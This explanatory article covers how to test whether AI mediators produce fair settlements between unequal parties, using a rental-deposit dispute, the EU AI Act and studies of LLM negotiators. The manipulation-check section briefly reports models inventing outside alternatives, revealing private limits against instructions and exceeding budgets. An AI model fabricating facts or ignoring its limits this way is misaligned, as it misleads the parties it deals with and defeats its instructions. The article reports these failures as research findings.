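# Testing whether AI mediators reach fair outcomes between unequal parties

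## Mediation between unequal parties and what a fairness test measures

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. An AI mediator is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that takes on this role. It can ask questions, relay messages, summarise positions and suggest terms, but it cannot impose a settlement. The two sides (the disputants) are seldom equally strong. One may argue better, know more, have less at stake, or have a better alternative if the talks fail. A fairness test measures whether such advantages change the terms of the settlement when the merits, meaning the facts and the law of the dispute, stay the same.

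### What a mediator does

A judge or an arbitrator (a private decision-maker whose award courts will generally enforce like a judgment) hears both sides and decides the dispute, but a mediator has no power to decide it. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, who described steering disputes through persuasion, trust and control of the process because they had no authority to do it any other way. Thirteen of them used the caucus, a private meeting with one side, where a mediator can ask questions that would embarrass a party in front of its opponent, such as whether it could really pay what it is offering. Mediators call this reality-testing. It can shift the terms even though the mediator has no formal power, because asking one side hard questions and the other gentle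 ones will lower only the first side's expectations.

Mediators differ in how much they assess the case itself. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk, draws out what each needs and leaves the terms to them. An evaluative mediator also assesses the case, often by predicting what a court would do, and sometimes proposes a figure. Among the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, those in divorce and workplace disputes kept to a facilitative role, while some in business disputes and small-claims courts were more directive.

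Language models can also do evaluative mediation. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a mediation blogger describes one attempt. His prompts have a model summarise the dispute, list the possible outcomes at trial, estimate the probability of each, calculate the expected value, and then propose a settlement. In twelve anonymised disputes, the proposal fell within 10% of the sum the parties had settled on. The test was informal, and he reports the result only for prompts he had already refined, so the method might do worse on new cases. Matching past settlements also does not show that a proposal is fair. If the weaker parties in those disputes gave up too much, a model that predicts their settlements accurately will recommend that the next weak party give up too much as well.

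### Bargaining terms and a dispute over a deposit

Whether a party should accept an offer depends on its alternative, which is what it would get without an agreement. Negotiation textbooks call this the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The alternative sets the party's reservation value, the worst settlement it would rationally accept. The bargaining zone is the range of settlements, if any, that both parties prefer to no agreement. A mediation that ends without agreement is an impasse, and it leaves each party with its alternative.

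Take a landlord who keeps a tenant's deposit. If a court applied the law correctly to the true facts, it would order the landlord to return $1,800 of it. That is the tenant's legal entitlement. But the tenant has to prove the facts, and has an 80% chance of doing so; if the proof fails, the court awards nothing. The expected judgment, which weights each possible award by its probability, is therefore

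0.8 × $1,800 + 0.2 × $0 = $1,440.

Going to court costs each side $300, whoever wins. After costs, the tenant has an 80% chance of gaining $1,500 and a 20% chance of losing $300, for an average gain of $1,140. The landlord has an 80% chance of paying $2,100 in total and a 20% chance of paying $300, for an average cost of $1,740. So the tenant should accept no less than $1,140, the landlord should pay no more than $1,740, and the bargaining zone lies between the two figures.

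The zone is $600 wide, the sum of the two sides' court costs. A settlement saves that money, and the parties bargain over who keeps it. The legal entitlement of $1,800 lies outside the zone. A landlord who calculates correctly will not pay that much to settle, however good the tenant's case, because the tenant might fail to prove it.

These figures rest on the assumptions that both parties know the odds, care only about the money, and are indifferent between a certain sum and a gamble with the same average. Real tenants and landlords will depart from all three, and several of the inequalities below are such departures.

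The simplest way to score a mediator is by its agreement rate, the share of mediations that end in a deal. This measure counts every settlement from $1,140 to $1,740 equally. A mediator whose cases all settled at $1,150 would score 100%, and so would one whose cases all settled at $1,730, though the tenant is $580 worse off with the first. The measure also counts deals outside that zone, so a tenant who misjudges the odds and takes $600 raises the agreement rate. A tenant who turns down a final offer of $900 lowers it, although court is worth $240 more to that tenant on average. Agreement rate can show that a mediator closes deals, which has some value given what court costs, but it doesn't show which party those deals favor.

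Mediators do not all treat agreement as the goal in any case. Many of those in the study by Garcia Ayala and colleagues judged their work by whether the parties could hold a civil conversation at the end. Sullivan, Shack and Henry, in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, ask whether an AI facilitator will focus primarily on settlement, where a skilled human would shift emphasis from one case to the next. (ADR is alternative dispute resolution, the umbrella term for arbitration, mediation and other procedures outside the courts.)

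### Four ways of being unequal

Assertiveness is how hard a party presses its demands, regardless of their merits. The landlord might open by offering nothing, repeat that position at every turn and call the tenant's photographs worthless. None of this changes the law, either side's chance of winning or the cost of a hearing, so the bargaining zone stays at $1,140 to $1,740. Assertiveness is therefore the easiest of the four to isolate in a test, because if the tenant gets less from a forceful landlord than from a mild one, no change in either side's real position can explain the difference.

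Unequal information works differently because it changes what a party believes about its own position. Suppose the tenant thinks the chance of winning is 50%. The tenant's estimated reservation value is then 0.5 × $1,800 − $300 = $600, so the tenant will accept offers far below the true value of $1,140 without any sense of having lost. AI tools can narrow or widen this kind of gap. Sullivan and colleagues point out that people without lawyers can use chatbots to prepare their case, but that those who know how to prompt a model and know enough law to catch its errors will benefit more.

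A party's stakes are how much the result matters to them, and how soon. A tenant may need the money this month for the deposit on another flat, while a landlord with forty flats is under no such pressure. The dollars and the odds are the same for both, but a one-in-five chance of ending up $300 poorer is more serious for the tenant, who may sensibly prefer a certain $1,000 to a gamble worth $1,140 on average.

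The last inequality is in the parties' alternatives to settling. If the tenant would have to miss several shifts to attend a hearing, raising the tenant's cost of going to court from $300 to $500, the tenant's reservation value falls to $940, while the landlord's stays at $1,740. This does move the zone, so a lower settlement may be a rational response to the tenant's situation, but people disagree about whether it is fair. Some think a settlement should reflect what each side could get elsewhere, since otherwise the stronger side has no reason to sign. Others object that the landlord owes the same $1,800 however many shifts the tenant would miss, so a mediator should not give the landlord a discount because the tenant would have difficulty attending court.

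### The test in four steps

The basic design is a controlled experiment on a dispute.

1. Fix the merits. Every run uses the same lease, the same photographs, the same law, and therefore the same $1,800 entitlement and 80% chance of proving it.
2. Vary one party's strength. The tester changes one of the four inequalities for one party and leaves everything else alone. With two changes at once, nobody can tell which of them moved the result.
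3. Run the mediation. The tester does this many times under each condition, since a language model can respond differently to the same material from one run to the next.
4. Compare the terms with a baseline, a figure for what a fair settlement would be. In the deposit dispute it might be the entitlement of $1,800, the expected judgment of $1,440 or whatever two equally strong parties agree on, and the same mediator can pass on one baseline and fail on another.

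Suppose that evenly matched disputants settle at $1,440 on average, and that the average drops to $1,260 when the only change is a more forceful landlord. Every run in both conditions ends in agreement, so the agreement rate doesn't show that an average of $180 has moved from the tenant to the landlord for a reason unrelated to the deposit.

The mediator may not have caused the loss, since forceful people may also do well in ordinary negotiation. To separate the two effects, the tester can have the same disputants bargain without a mediator. If the forceful landlord gains $300 that way, mediation has reduced the advantage to $180, but if the landlord gains only $50, mediation has increased it. A mediator can therefore fall short of a fair result and still be better than no mediator, which matters to a court deciding whether to offer one.

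A test of this kind measures only the terms of the agreement. Sullivan and colleagues worry that quantitative measures will crowd out attention to how people experience the process, and they expect interviews and other qualitative work to become more important for understanding how parties experience bias and power imbalance. The concern is reasonable, because a tenant may feel well treated and leave with $1,150, or feel bullied and leave with $1,600, and the terms alone will not distinguish comfort from fairness. But interviews can also miss unfairness, because a satisfied tenant who never learned the odds cannot report a loss of several hundred dollars.

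### Where AI is already in use

Most current AI mediation tools assist a trained human mediator rather than lead the mediation, according to *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. They search documents, suggest questions that might bring out the parties' interests, propose offers and predict whether the other side will accept them. Sullivan and colleagues, writing for the Resolution Systems Institute, list court chatbots that give legal information, coaches that prepare parties for mediation, assistants that draft settlement proposals for mediators, and some tools that mediate issues themselves.

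Arbitration has gone further. In autumn 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of dispute resolution, launched an AI Arbitrator for documents-only construction cases. It evaluates the merits and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before the AAA issues it (LawNext, *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool*, 2026). In March the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to give a single party a simulated decision based on its own submissions. The product page, American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator*, lists among its uses finding the strengths and vulnerabilities in a position and working out whether mediation is the right path. A party that has used such a tool will come to mediation with a better idea of its odds than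 an opponent who has not, which is the information inequality described above. The American Arbitration Association (2026) has also released an AI drafting tool for mediation, but it drafts the agreement to enter mediation, not the settlement.

The Program on Negotiation describes a case in which a chatbot used in a mediation took on a role closer to an arbitrator's. A landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a lease, who would pay no more than $120,000. When talks stalled, the mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept the answer secret. Both sides agreed to accept it, unseen, if they could not settle. They then settled at $270,000; ChatGPT's figure was $275,000. The hidden figure had replaced going to court as each side's alternative to a settlement, and it would have decided the matter if the talks had failed. ChatGPT's figure was also exactly half of the landlord's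 demand, which may be coincidence. But if the model simply halved the demand, a demand of $700,000 would have produced a recommendation of $350,000 on the same merits.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk list, in Annex III, point 8(a), includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete case, as well as AI intended for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". On that wording alone, an AI mediator that assesses a tenant's claim looks high-risk.

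The European Commission reads the provision more narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Mediation counts as alternative dispute resolution, but an AI system falls under point 8(a) only if the outcome of the procedure has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award generally has such effects, while a voluntary agreement or non-binding recommendation does not, so most AI mediators would fall outside point 8(a). The boundary is unclear, because EU law also allows parties to have a court or other competent authority make their mediated agreement enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment. The Commission leaves legal effects to be decided case by case under national law, and the draft does not specify how point 8(a) applies to an AI mediator whose users have their agreement made enforceable.

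In the deposit dispute, an AI system that drafts a small-claims judgment on the $1,800 is high-risk, and the Commission gives draft small-claims decisions as an example. An AI mediator that leads the tenant to settle for $1,150 normally is not, even if it has assessed the same evidence under the same law. The difference is the tenant's consent, which is a reasonable safeguard between equals but a weaker one if the tenant agreed because the landlord was more forceful or better informed.

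Even where point 8(a) covers a system, the obligations do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems to that day. In general, systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Chatbots of any classification, however, have already had to tell users that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). For consumer disputes, the Commission also points to the 2025 amendments to a separate directive, under which parties must be told of any automated means in the decision-making process and may request human review of the outcome. It is unclear how much this helps a tenant who has already signed a settlement, since an AI mediator makes no decision for a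 human to review.

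## Making one party weaker, and checking that it is

Testing an AI mediator on unequal parties requires making one party weaker. When language models play the disputants, the tester does this by changing one side's instructions, but the change may have no effect. A model playing a desperate tenant may bargain exactly like a model playing a comfortable one. If a mediator then brings both tenants to $1,440, it has not corrected an inequality, because the two tenants bargained the same way to begin with.

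### Building assertiveness

The usual tool is a persona, a paragraph in the prompt that describes how a party behaves. The dispute simulator AgentMediation, for example, bases its personas on five conflict modes that Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann published in 1974. Thomas and Kilmann place behaviour in a conflict on two scales. Assertiveness is how far people pursue their own concerns, and cooperativeness is how far they try to meet the other side's. In the deposit dispute, a landlord in each mode would act roughly like this:

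- Competing (assertive, uncooperative): offers nothing and argues until the tenant gives up.
- Accommodating (unassertive, cooperative): pays what the tenant asks, to keep the peace.
- Avoiding (unassertive, uncooperative): puts off replying and changes the subject.
- Collaborating (assertive, cooperative): insists on covering the real damage, but looks for terms that also suit the tenant.
- Compromising (in the middle on both scales): proposes to split the difference.

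Thomas and Kilmann wrote the modes for a questionnaire in which people choose between pairs of statements about themselves. The mode names are too vague to use as instructions, since one model may interpret "competing" as firm and another as abusive. The tester has to specify the behaviour, for example opening at $0, conceding no more than $50 a turn and disputing every photograph.

Moving the landlord from accommodating to competing also changes two things at once, because the landlord becomes more assertive and less cooperative. If the tenant then gets less, either change could be the reason. Moving the landlord from accommodating to collaborating changes only assertiveness. So does moving from avoiding to competing, although a landlord who avoids the dispute may never make an offer.

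The persona should not change the landlord's limit. A landlord told never to back down may refuse to pay $1,500, even though going to court costs $1,740 on average. The tester has then changed the landlord's reservation value as well as their manner. To prevent this, the tester can tell both the mild and the forceful landlord to settle for anything up to $1,740 rather than go to court.

A party's manner includes both the numbers it proposes and the words it uses. A landlord can be forceful by opening at $0 or by calling the tenant's evidence worthless, and a polite landlord can open at $0 too. Testing the two separately is worthwhile because some of the evidence below suggests that the opening number matters more than the tone.

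### Building the other three inequalities

To make information unequal, both sides receive the lease and the photographs, but only one side receives the fact under test. That fact can be about the strength of the case. For example, the landlord's briefing might give the tenant's true 80% chance of winning while the tenant's briefing suggests 50%. The fact can also be about the other side, such as the lowest offer they would take. A landlord who learns that the tenant will accept anything above $1,140 can offer $1,150 and refuse to go higher, even if the tenant knows the odds.

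Language models complicate the first kind, because a model playing an ignorant tenant may know a good deal about deposit law from its training, even if its briefing omits it. One solution is to invent a jurisdiction with its own rules. Another is to withhold something the model could not have learned in training, such as an inspection report on the flat in dispute. The report exists in every run, so the merits stay the same and only who has read it changes.

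A worse alternative to agreement is the simplest disadvantage to build because it can be stated as a number. For the tenant who would miss shifts to attend a hearing, the briefing gives $940 as the average result without an agreement. Including the figure is safer than giving only the story, since a model may not work out what the shifts are worth.

Stakes are harder to vary on their own, because changing them tends to change the alternative as well. Suppose the tenant will owe a $200 late fee on the next flat unless the landlord pays during the talks. Failing to settle now costs the tenant $200 more, so the tenant should accept anything above $940. The figure is the same for the tenant who would miss shifts, so the tester, who meant to add time pressure, has worsened the tenant's alternative instead.

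Charging the tenant $20 for each round of talks avoids the problem. The tenant has paid the charge whether the talks end in a settlement or in court, so in every round a settlement still has to be worth more to the tenant than the $1,140 court case, and the bargaining zone does not move. But ten rounds cost the tenant $200 and the landlord nothing, so the landlord can gain by stalling.

Economists often express the same pressure as a discount factor, a number below one that multiplies the value of a deal for every round it takes to reach. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, put discount factors into the prompts of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which then bargained over supply contracts 9,840 times. Both sides knew the figures. These measures of patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental conditions produced in how the parties split the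 gains. Unequal patience can therefore have a large effect on models when it is stated as part of the payoffs.

### The same inequalities with people

A tester can decide what a person earns in the experiment, but cannot change the person's temperament or wealth. If each dollar in the dispute is worth one cent of bonus, a participant playing the tenant takes home $11.40 when the talks fail, or $9.40 in the condition with the weaker alternative. Charging 20 cents a round creates the time pressure. Private briefing sheets work the same way for people as for models.

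*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an experiment of this type, in which people bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. Both sides had the same description of the house and the same recent sale prices nearby. Each also had a private valuation, $235,000 for the buyer and $225,000 for the seller. The median price was $230,000, halfway between the two valuations. This even split makes the set-up a good starting point for a test, because a tester who then weakens one side can see any movement away from the middle.

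Assertiveness is harder to isolate. If researchers sort participants by how assertive they already are, the more assertive group may also be richer or more experienced. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) illustrates the problem. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. Some employees asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way and others asked for aggressive bargaining. The aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect, and aggressive buyers did not pay less either. Because the employees chose their own instructions, the result is only weak evidence that aggression makes no difference.

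A scripted opponent avoids this problem. An actor or a language model plays the landlord with fixed offers and fixed lines, so everyone who gets the same version faces the same pressure, and chance alone decides who gets the forceful one. But a scripted opponent cannot respond to a good argument, and a participant who notices this may stop arguing. Testers can instead ask a random half of the participants to bargain hard, which keeps the conversation natural, but they must then check how many of them did.

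### One change at a time, in both roles

The prompts that Shah and colleagues used to create powerful and powerless bargainers show why testers should make each change separately. Their strong seller owns a house in high demand, has no financial pressure to sell and is confident that the house is one of the best in the area. That one paragraph gives the seller a better alternative, lower stakes and something close to an assertive persona. If the strong seller had got a higher price, nobody could have told which of the three was responsible.

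In real disputes, these advantages tend to come together. A landlord with forty flats has been to court before, can wait, and hardly notices one deposit. So there is also a case for testing the inequalities in combination, to see whether two together cost the weaker party more than the sum of each alone. Bluffing is a likely example. A forceful landlord who calls the claim hopeless may gain nothing against a tenant who knows it has an 80% chance of succeeding, but save hundreds of dollars against one who doesn't. A test that varied only the landlord's manner, with well-informed tenants throughout, would miss this.

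The number of mediations grows quickly, though. Four inequalities, each present or absent, make 16 combinations. If the landlord and the tenant each take a turn on the weak side, there are 31 conditions, and running each one 50 times takes 1,550 mediations. It makes more sense to test each inequality alone first, then combine only the pairs where the tester has a particular reason to expect one to amplify the other.

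Each party takes a turn as the weaker one because roles carry advantages of their own. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, from price to warranty. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). Even when neither party was made weaker, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446.

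When the researchers told only the buyer what the other side wanted, the buyer scored 0.666 and the other side 0.440. That is a gap of 0.226, but the gap was already 0.204 when neither party had extra information, so this condition alone would greatly overstate the effect of being informed. A swap test corrects for this by running the dispute again with the parties' strengths exchanged and the merits unchanged. In the deposit dispute, the first run has a forceful landlord and a mild tenant, and the second makes the tenant forceful and the landlord mild.

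### Do simulated parties behave as labelled?

Early evidence suggested that a persona was enough to change the result of a negotiation. In NegotiationArena, which Bianchi and colleagues released in 2024, models such as GPT-4 divided money, traded goods and haggled over prices, sometimes with a hostile or desperate persona. Shah and colleagues put the largest gain from such behavioural cues at 20%. But pretending to be desperate was one of the tactics that improved a model's results, so a tester who used that persona to make a party weaker would have made it stronger.

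Shah and colleagues tested power more directly. They used the house sale again, this time with four small OpenAI models and six scenarios: a strong seller, a weak seller, a strong buyer, a weak buyer, both strong and both weak. The weak buyer, for instance, has young children, an impatient wife and no other house in view. The same model played both sides, and these were the median prices when only one side was strong or weak:

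| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini settled at the same price whoever had the power, one at the top of the bargaining zone and the other at the bottom. With o4-mini, sellers did better when they were weak. With GPT-4.1-mini, the price moved $3,800 in the expected direction for buyers and did not move for sellers. When the researchers removed the description of the house and the neighbouring sales, every model except GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $225,000 in all six scenarios.

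Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore leverage, but their prompts could also explain the result. In its prompt, the weak seller wants to sell "come what may" but will accept nothing below $225,000, which is also the strong seller's floor. Weak and strong buyers have the same ceiling of $235,000. Since no party's reservation value changes, it was sensible for a model to ignore the story and bargain by the numbers. Both kinds of buyer are also given a target of $225,000, which may be why so many of them opened there. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to a story about weakness than of how they respond to weakness itself, and it covers only small models from 2024 and 2025. It still matters for testing mediators, because a story is the easiest way to write an inequality into a test, and these stories mostly failed to make a party weaker.

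Giving one side extra information can also fail to give it an advantage, even when the model has plainly taken the information in. In the car sale, Cosentino and colleagues gave one side a ranked list of what the other side cared about, along with advice to demand concessions in return and keep as much of the gain as possible. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. They found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016.

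The sellers had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that, by the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of what informed agents wrote about the other side's main priorities was correct. But the sellers mostly used this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for anything in return.

Across 123 sedan negotiations, the final price closely followed the first price either side mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign opening prices at random. It is still a strong reason to control the opening offer in any test of assertiveness, particularly as that offer may also influence a mediator.

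An experiment with a different kind of information had the opposite result. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had a supplier and a purchaser bargain over a single price. In one version the supplier's cost was $40 and the purchaser's limit was $120, and in another they were $70 and $150, so there was always $80 to divide. The supplier first had no inside knowledge, then a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, then confirmation of the hurry and that the purchaser had no other supplier, and finally the purchaser's exact limit as well. Suppliers did best at the last stage, capturing up to 56% of the $80 in the first version (a price of about $85) and 68% in the second (about $124).

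The results before that stage are erratic. The vague hint slightly reduced the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other, and in the second version the confirmed facts led to almost no agreements. With only three runs per condition, chance could account for much of this. According to a note to the results, the data also do not establish which records of agreement and failure belong to which condition. The third stage is hard to interpret because it adds two facts at once. The final step is the easiest to interpret because it adds only the purchaser's limit.

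The two experiments may differ because a limit is much easier to use than a list of preferences. The supplier always spoke first, so it could use the limit to choose its opening figure, and opening figures strongly influence the outcome. The car seller had to plan trades across ten terms over many turns, which the models did badly. If that is right, the deposit dispute is closer to the supplier's case, since the parties are arguing over one sum. A landlord who knows about the $1,140 will probably use it. The effect might be much smaller in a dispute that also involved a reference letter and a payment schedule.

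### Giving one side a weaker model

A tester can also weaken a party by having a less capable model bargain for it. This mixes several inequalities, since a weaker model may press less firmly, overlook facts and lose track of its own limit. But the effect is worth knowing because parties to real disputes may well have AI help of unequal quality.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, but weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did. A test that used the weak agent only as a buyer would have made the capability gap look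 almost harmless. These figures come from 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so they exclude any losses the weak agents suffered by failing to agree.

Wealth may be a poor way to represent strength. In the same study, Zhu and colleagues varied the buyer's budget from below the seller's cost to well above the retail price. Buyers with more money negotiated smaller discounts, with a difference of almost nine percentage points between the extremes. Many accepted the first price within their budget. A landlord whose briefing mentions a large bank balance might therefore bargain less hard than the other party.

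Liang and Xu found that the company behind a model can matter more than how capable the model is. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer captured 37.9% of the gains and the weaker GPT-5-mini captured 35.2%. But when the leading models of different companies faced each other, swapping their roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Even when a model bargained with a copy of itself, the split usually favoured one role. Buyers took 40% of the gains on average for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Using the same model for the landlord and the tenant removes the difference in capability, but a tester still needs the swap test to account for any advantage one role has.

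Project Deal tested whether people notice when a weaker model represents them. Anthropic ran four copies of its employee market in parallel. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average than one with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

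Participants mostly did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when they ranked the results, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The participants were colleagues trading household items with $100 from their employer, and a tenant with most of a month's rent at issue might examine a deal more closely. But the participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, which a tenant would not.

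### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check is a measurement that confirms a treatment did what the experimenters intended. Project Deal rules out asking participants afterwards whether they were at a disadvantage as such a check, because many of them will say no even when the prices show that they were.

A better first check is what each party believes before the talks. The tester privately asks the tenant for the lowest settlement they would accept and their chance of winning in court. The answers should be $1,140 and 80% in the ordinary condition, and $940 and 80% if the tenant would miss shifts. People can answer in a short quiz. With models, the tester can question a separate copy so that the answers don't affect the negotiation. Wrong answers show that the briefing has failed, but right answers are not enough, as the well-informed car sellers showed.

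Raters should read the transcripts without knowing which landlord was meant to be forceful. They should rate that landlord as more forceful and find that both landlords used the same evidence. Another language model can do much of the rating if people check a sample. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label bargaining strategies in this way. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with human annotators averaged 0.62, close to the 0.67 among three human annotators. SoCRATES, a test of AI mediators, includes a similar check that simulated parties keep to their personas.

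Testers should use the same reading to check whether a party reveals private information or invents an alternative. Several of Shah and colleagues' sellers revealed their lowest price early, against instructions, and o4-mini made up an alternative 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. If a simulated tenant falsely claims to have a free lawyer, the landlord will bargain as though it were true, and the tenant's alternative is no longer the one the tester set.

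Some models also exceed the limits they are given. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6%. Liang and Xu found that their least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the best. These failures are a good reason to use capable models as disputants.

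However, a settlement outside the bargaining zone can result from the inequality itself, not just from a malfunction. If a tenant who knows the odds signs for $900, the simulation has probably gone wrong. But if the tenant wrongly believes the odds are 50%, the inequality was supposed to produce that settlement, and discarding the run would hide the harm.

None of these checks shows that the inequality affects the outcome. To test that, the tester needs the runs without a mediator, once with equal parties and once with unequal ones. If equal parties settle at $1,440 and the forceful landlord does too, the persona has had no effect, and a mediator that reaches $1,440 can't be credited with protecting the tenant. A fall to $1,260 with the mediator present would still be a finding, because it would mean that the mediator responds to pressure that the tenant had resisted.

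The comparison needs enough runs to detect a difference of this size. If settlements typically vary by $150 from their average, 100 runs in each condition measure the difference between the two averages to within about $42, at the usual 95% confidence. Three runs in each measure it to within about $240 at best, which is too imprecise to reliably detect a $180 loss. The comparison should also include runs that end in impasse, counting what each side would get from going to court as its outcome. In the car sale, giving the seller information raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 22%, and a tester who looked only at signed deals would have missed this increase.

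If the inequality fails these checks, the tester can rewrite the instructions and try again on practice disputes. The wording has to stay fixed once the mediated runs begin, because a tester who kept adjusting the landlord's instructions while watching the mediator's results could make almost any mediator look fair.

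## Baselines for a fair settlement

When one party is reliably weaker, the tester has to choose a baseline for a fair settlement. It can come from the law, from a run of the same dispute between equal parties, or from a formula in bargaining theory. All three can produce $1,440 in the original deposit dispute, but they give different amounts when going to court would cost one side more than the other.

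### What a court would award

The simplest legal baseline is the full entitlement, which is $1,800 in the deposit dispute. It depends on the true facts, which are uncertain in a real dispute but known to a tester who invents one. The argument for this baseline is that the landlord owes the full amount even if the tenant's proof is weak. The parties may also have unequal evidence, as when a landlord with forty flats keeps dated inventories and the tenant has a few photographs on a phone.

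The tenant's entitlement of $1,800 lies outside the bargaining zone, so a landlord who knows the odds won't agree to pay it. With such a landlord, a mediator tested against the entitlement would fail every time, however it treated the two sides. The entitlement is more useful for measuring how much the tenant gave up, and why. A tenant who settles for $1,260 gives up $540, of which $360 is explained by the risk of failing to prove the case. Only the remaining $180 needs another explanation.

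The expected judgment already includes the risk. If a court might award A₁, A₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected judgment is

J = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + …

which is $1,440 for the deposit. No single tenant ever collects that sum, because the court awards either $1,800 or nothing. It is the average that many tenants with the same evidence would collect if they all went to court.

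With court costs included, this figure gives two reservation values: $1,140 for the tenant (J minus the tenant's costs) and $1,740 for the landlord (J plus the landlord's costs). These are the limits of a rational settlement, but they don't determine which point between them is fair. At $1,150, for example, the landlord keeps $590 of the $600 that the parties save by settling.

The bargaining zone also depends on who pays the legal costs. The figures so far assume that each side pays its own. If the loser paid both sides' costs, the tenant could expect 0.8 × $1,800 − 0.2 × $600 = $1,320, and the landlord would expect to pay 0.8 × $2,400 = $1,920. The whole zone would move up by $180, though the lease, the evidence and the law on deposits would be unchanged. For a fairness test, the expected judgment before costs is usually the best legal baseline, because it depends only on the merits.

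The expected judgment leaves out anything a court would not award. Suppose the expected judgment is $1,440, and a reference letter is worth $200 to the tenant and would take the landlord $20 worth of effort. A settlement of $1,330 plus the letter is worth $1,530 to the tenant, $90 more than the expected judgment, but a test that counts only cash would record a loss of $110.

### Where the legal answer comes from

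A tester who invents a dispute can set a tenant's chance of winning at 80%, but for a dispute based on a real file, someone has to estimate the odds. *Incorporating Fairness into Development of an Integrated Multi-agent Online Dispute Resolution Environment* (Abrahams, Bellucci and Zeleznikow, 2010) describes a system that does this for divorcing couples in Australia. In its worked example, the couple's wealth is average, the wife has contributed more, and she will need more in future. A family-law expert estimated how likely each court outcome was before considering these three facts, and how often each fact would occur with each outcome. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives a 52% chance that the wife receives 60% of the property and a 48% chance of an equal split.

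The system reports the 60% split because it is the most likely one, but the expected judgment is 0.52 × 60% + 0.48 × 50%, or about 55%. On property worth $270,000, the total in another example from the same source, the difference is roughly $13,000. A tester who used the most likely outcome as the baseline would conclude that a wife who got 55% had received too little, even though she had received the expected value of her claim.

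The third outcome, 60% to the husband, gets a probability of zero because of a single estimate, that a wife who had contributed more would never appear in such a case. No other evidence can outweigh that estimate. Changing it from zero to 10% lowers the wife's expected share by only about one percentage point here, but testers should vary any figure that rests on one person's judgment in the same way.

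Abrahams and colleagues call the predicted court split a party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), but that figure leaves out the cost of going to court. If a mediator tells a tenant that the alternative to settling is worth $1,440, the tenant may turn down an offer of $1,300, even though court would bring only $1,140 on average after costs.

A panel gives a safer baseline than one expert. Its members should read the same file separately, without seeing the settlement or knowing which party was forceful, and each should list the possible awards and their probabilities. Suppose five housing lawyers put the tenant's chance of winning $1,800 at 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%. Their expected judgments run from $1,080 to $1,620, with a median of $1,440. The tester should report both the range and the median. A settlement of $1,260 falls inside the range, so the legal baseline alone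 cannot show that it is unfair. But if the same case settles at $1,440 between equal parties and at $1,260 when the landlord is forceful, the tenant has lost $180 whichever lawyer is right.

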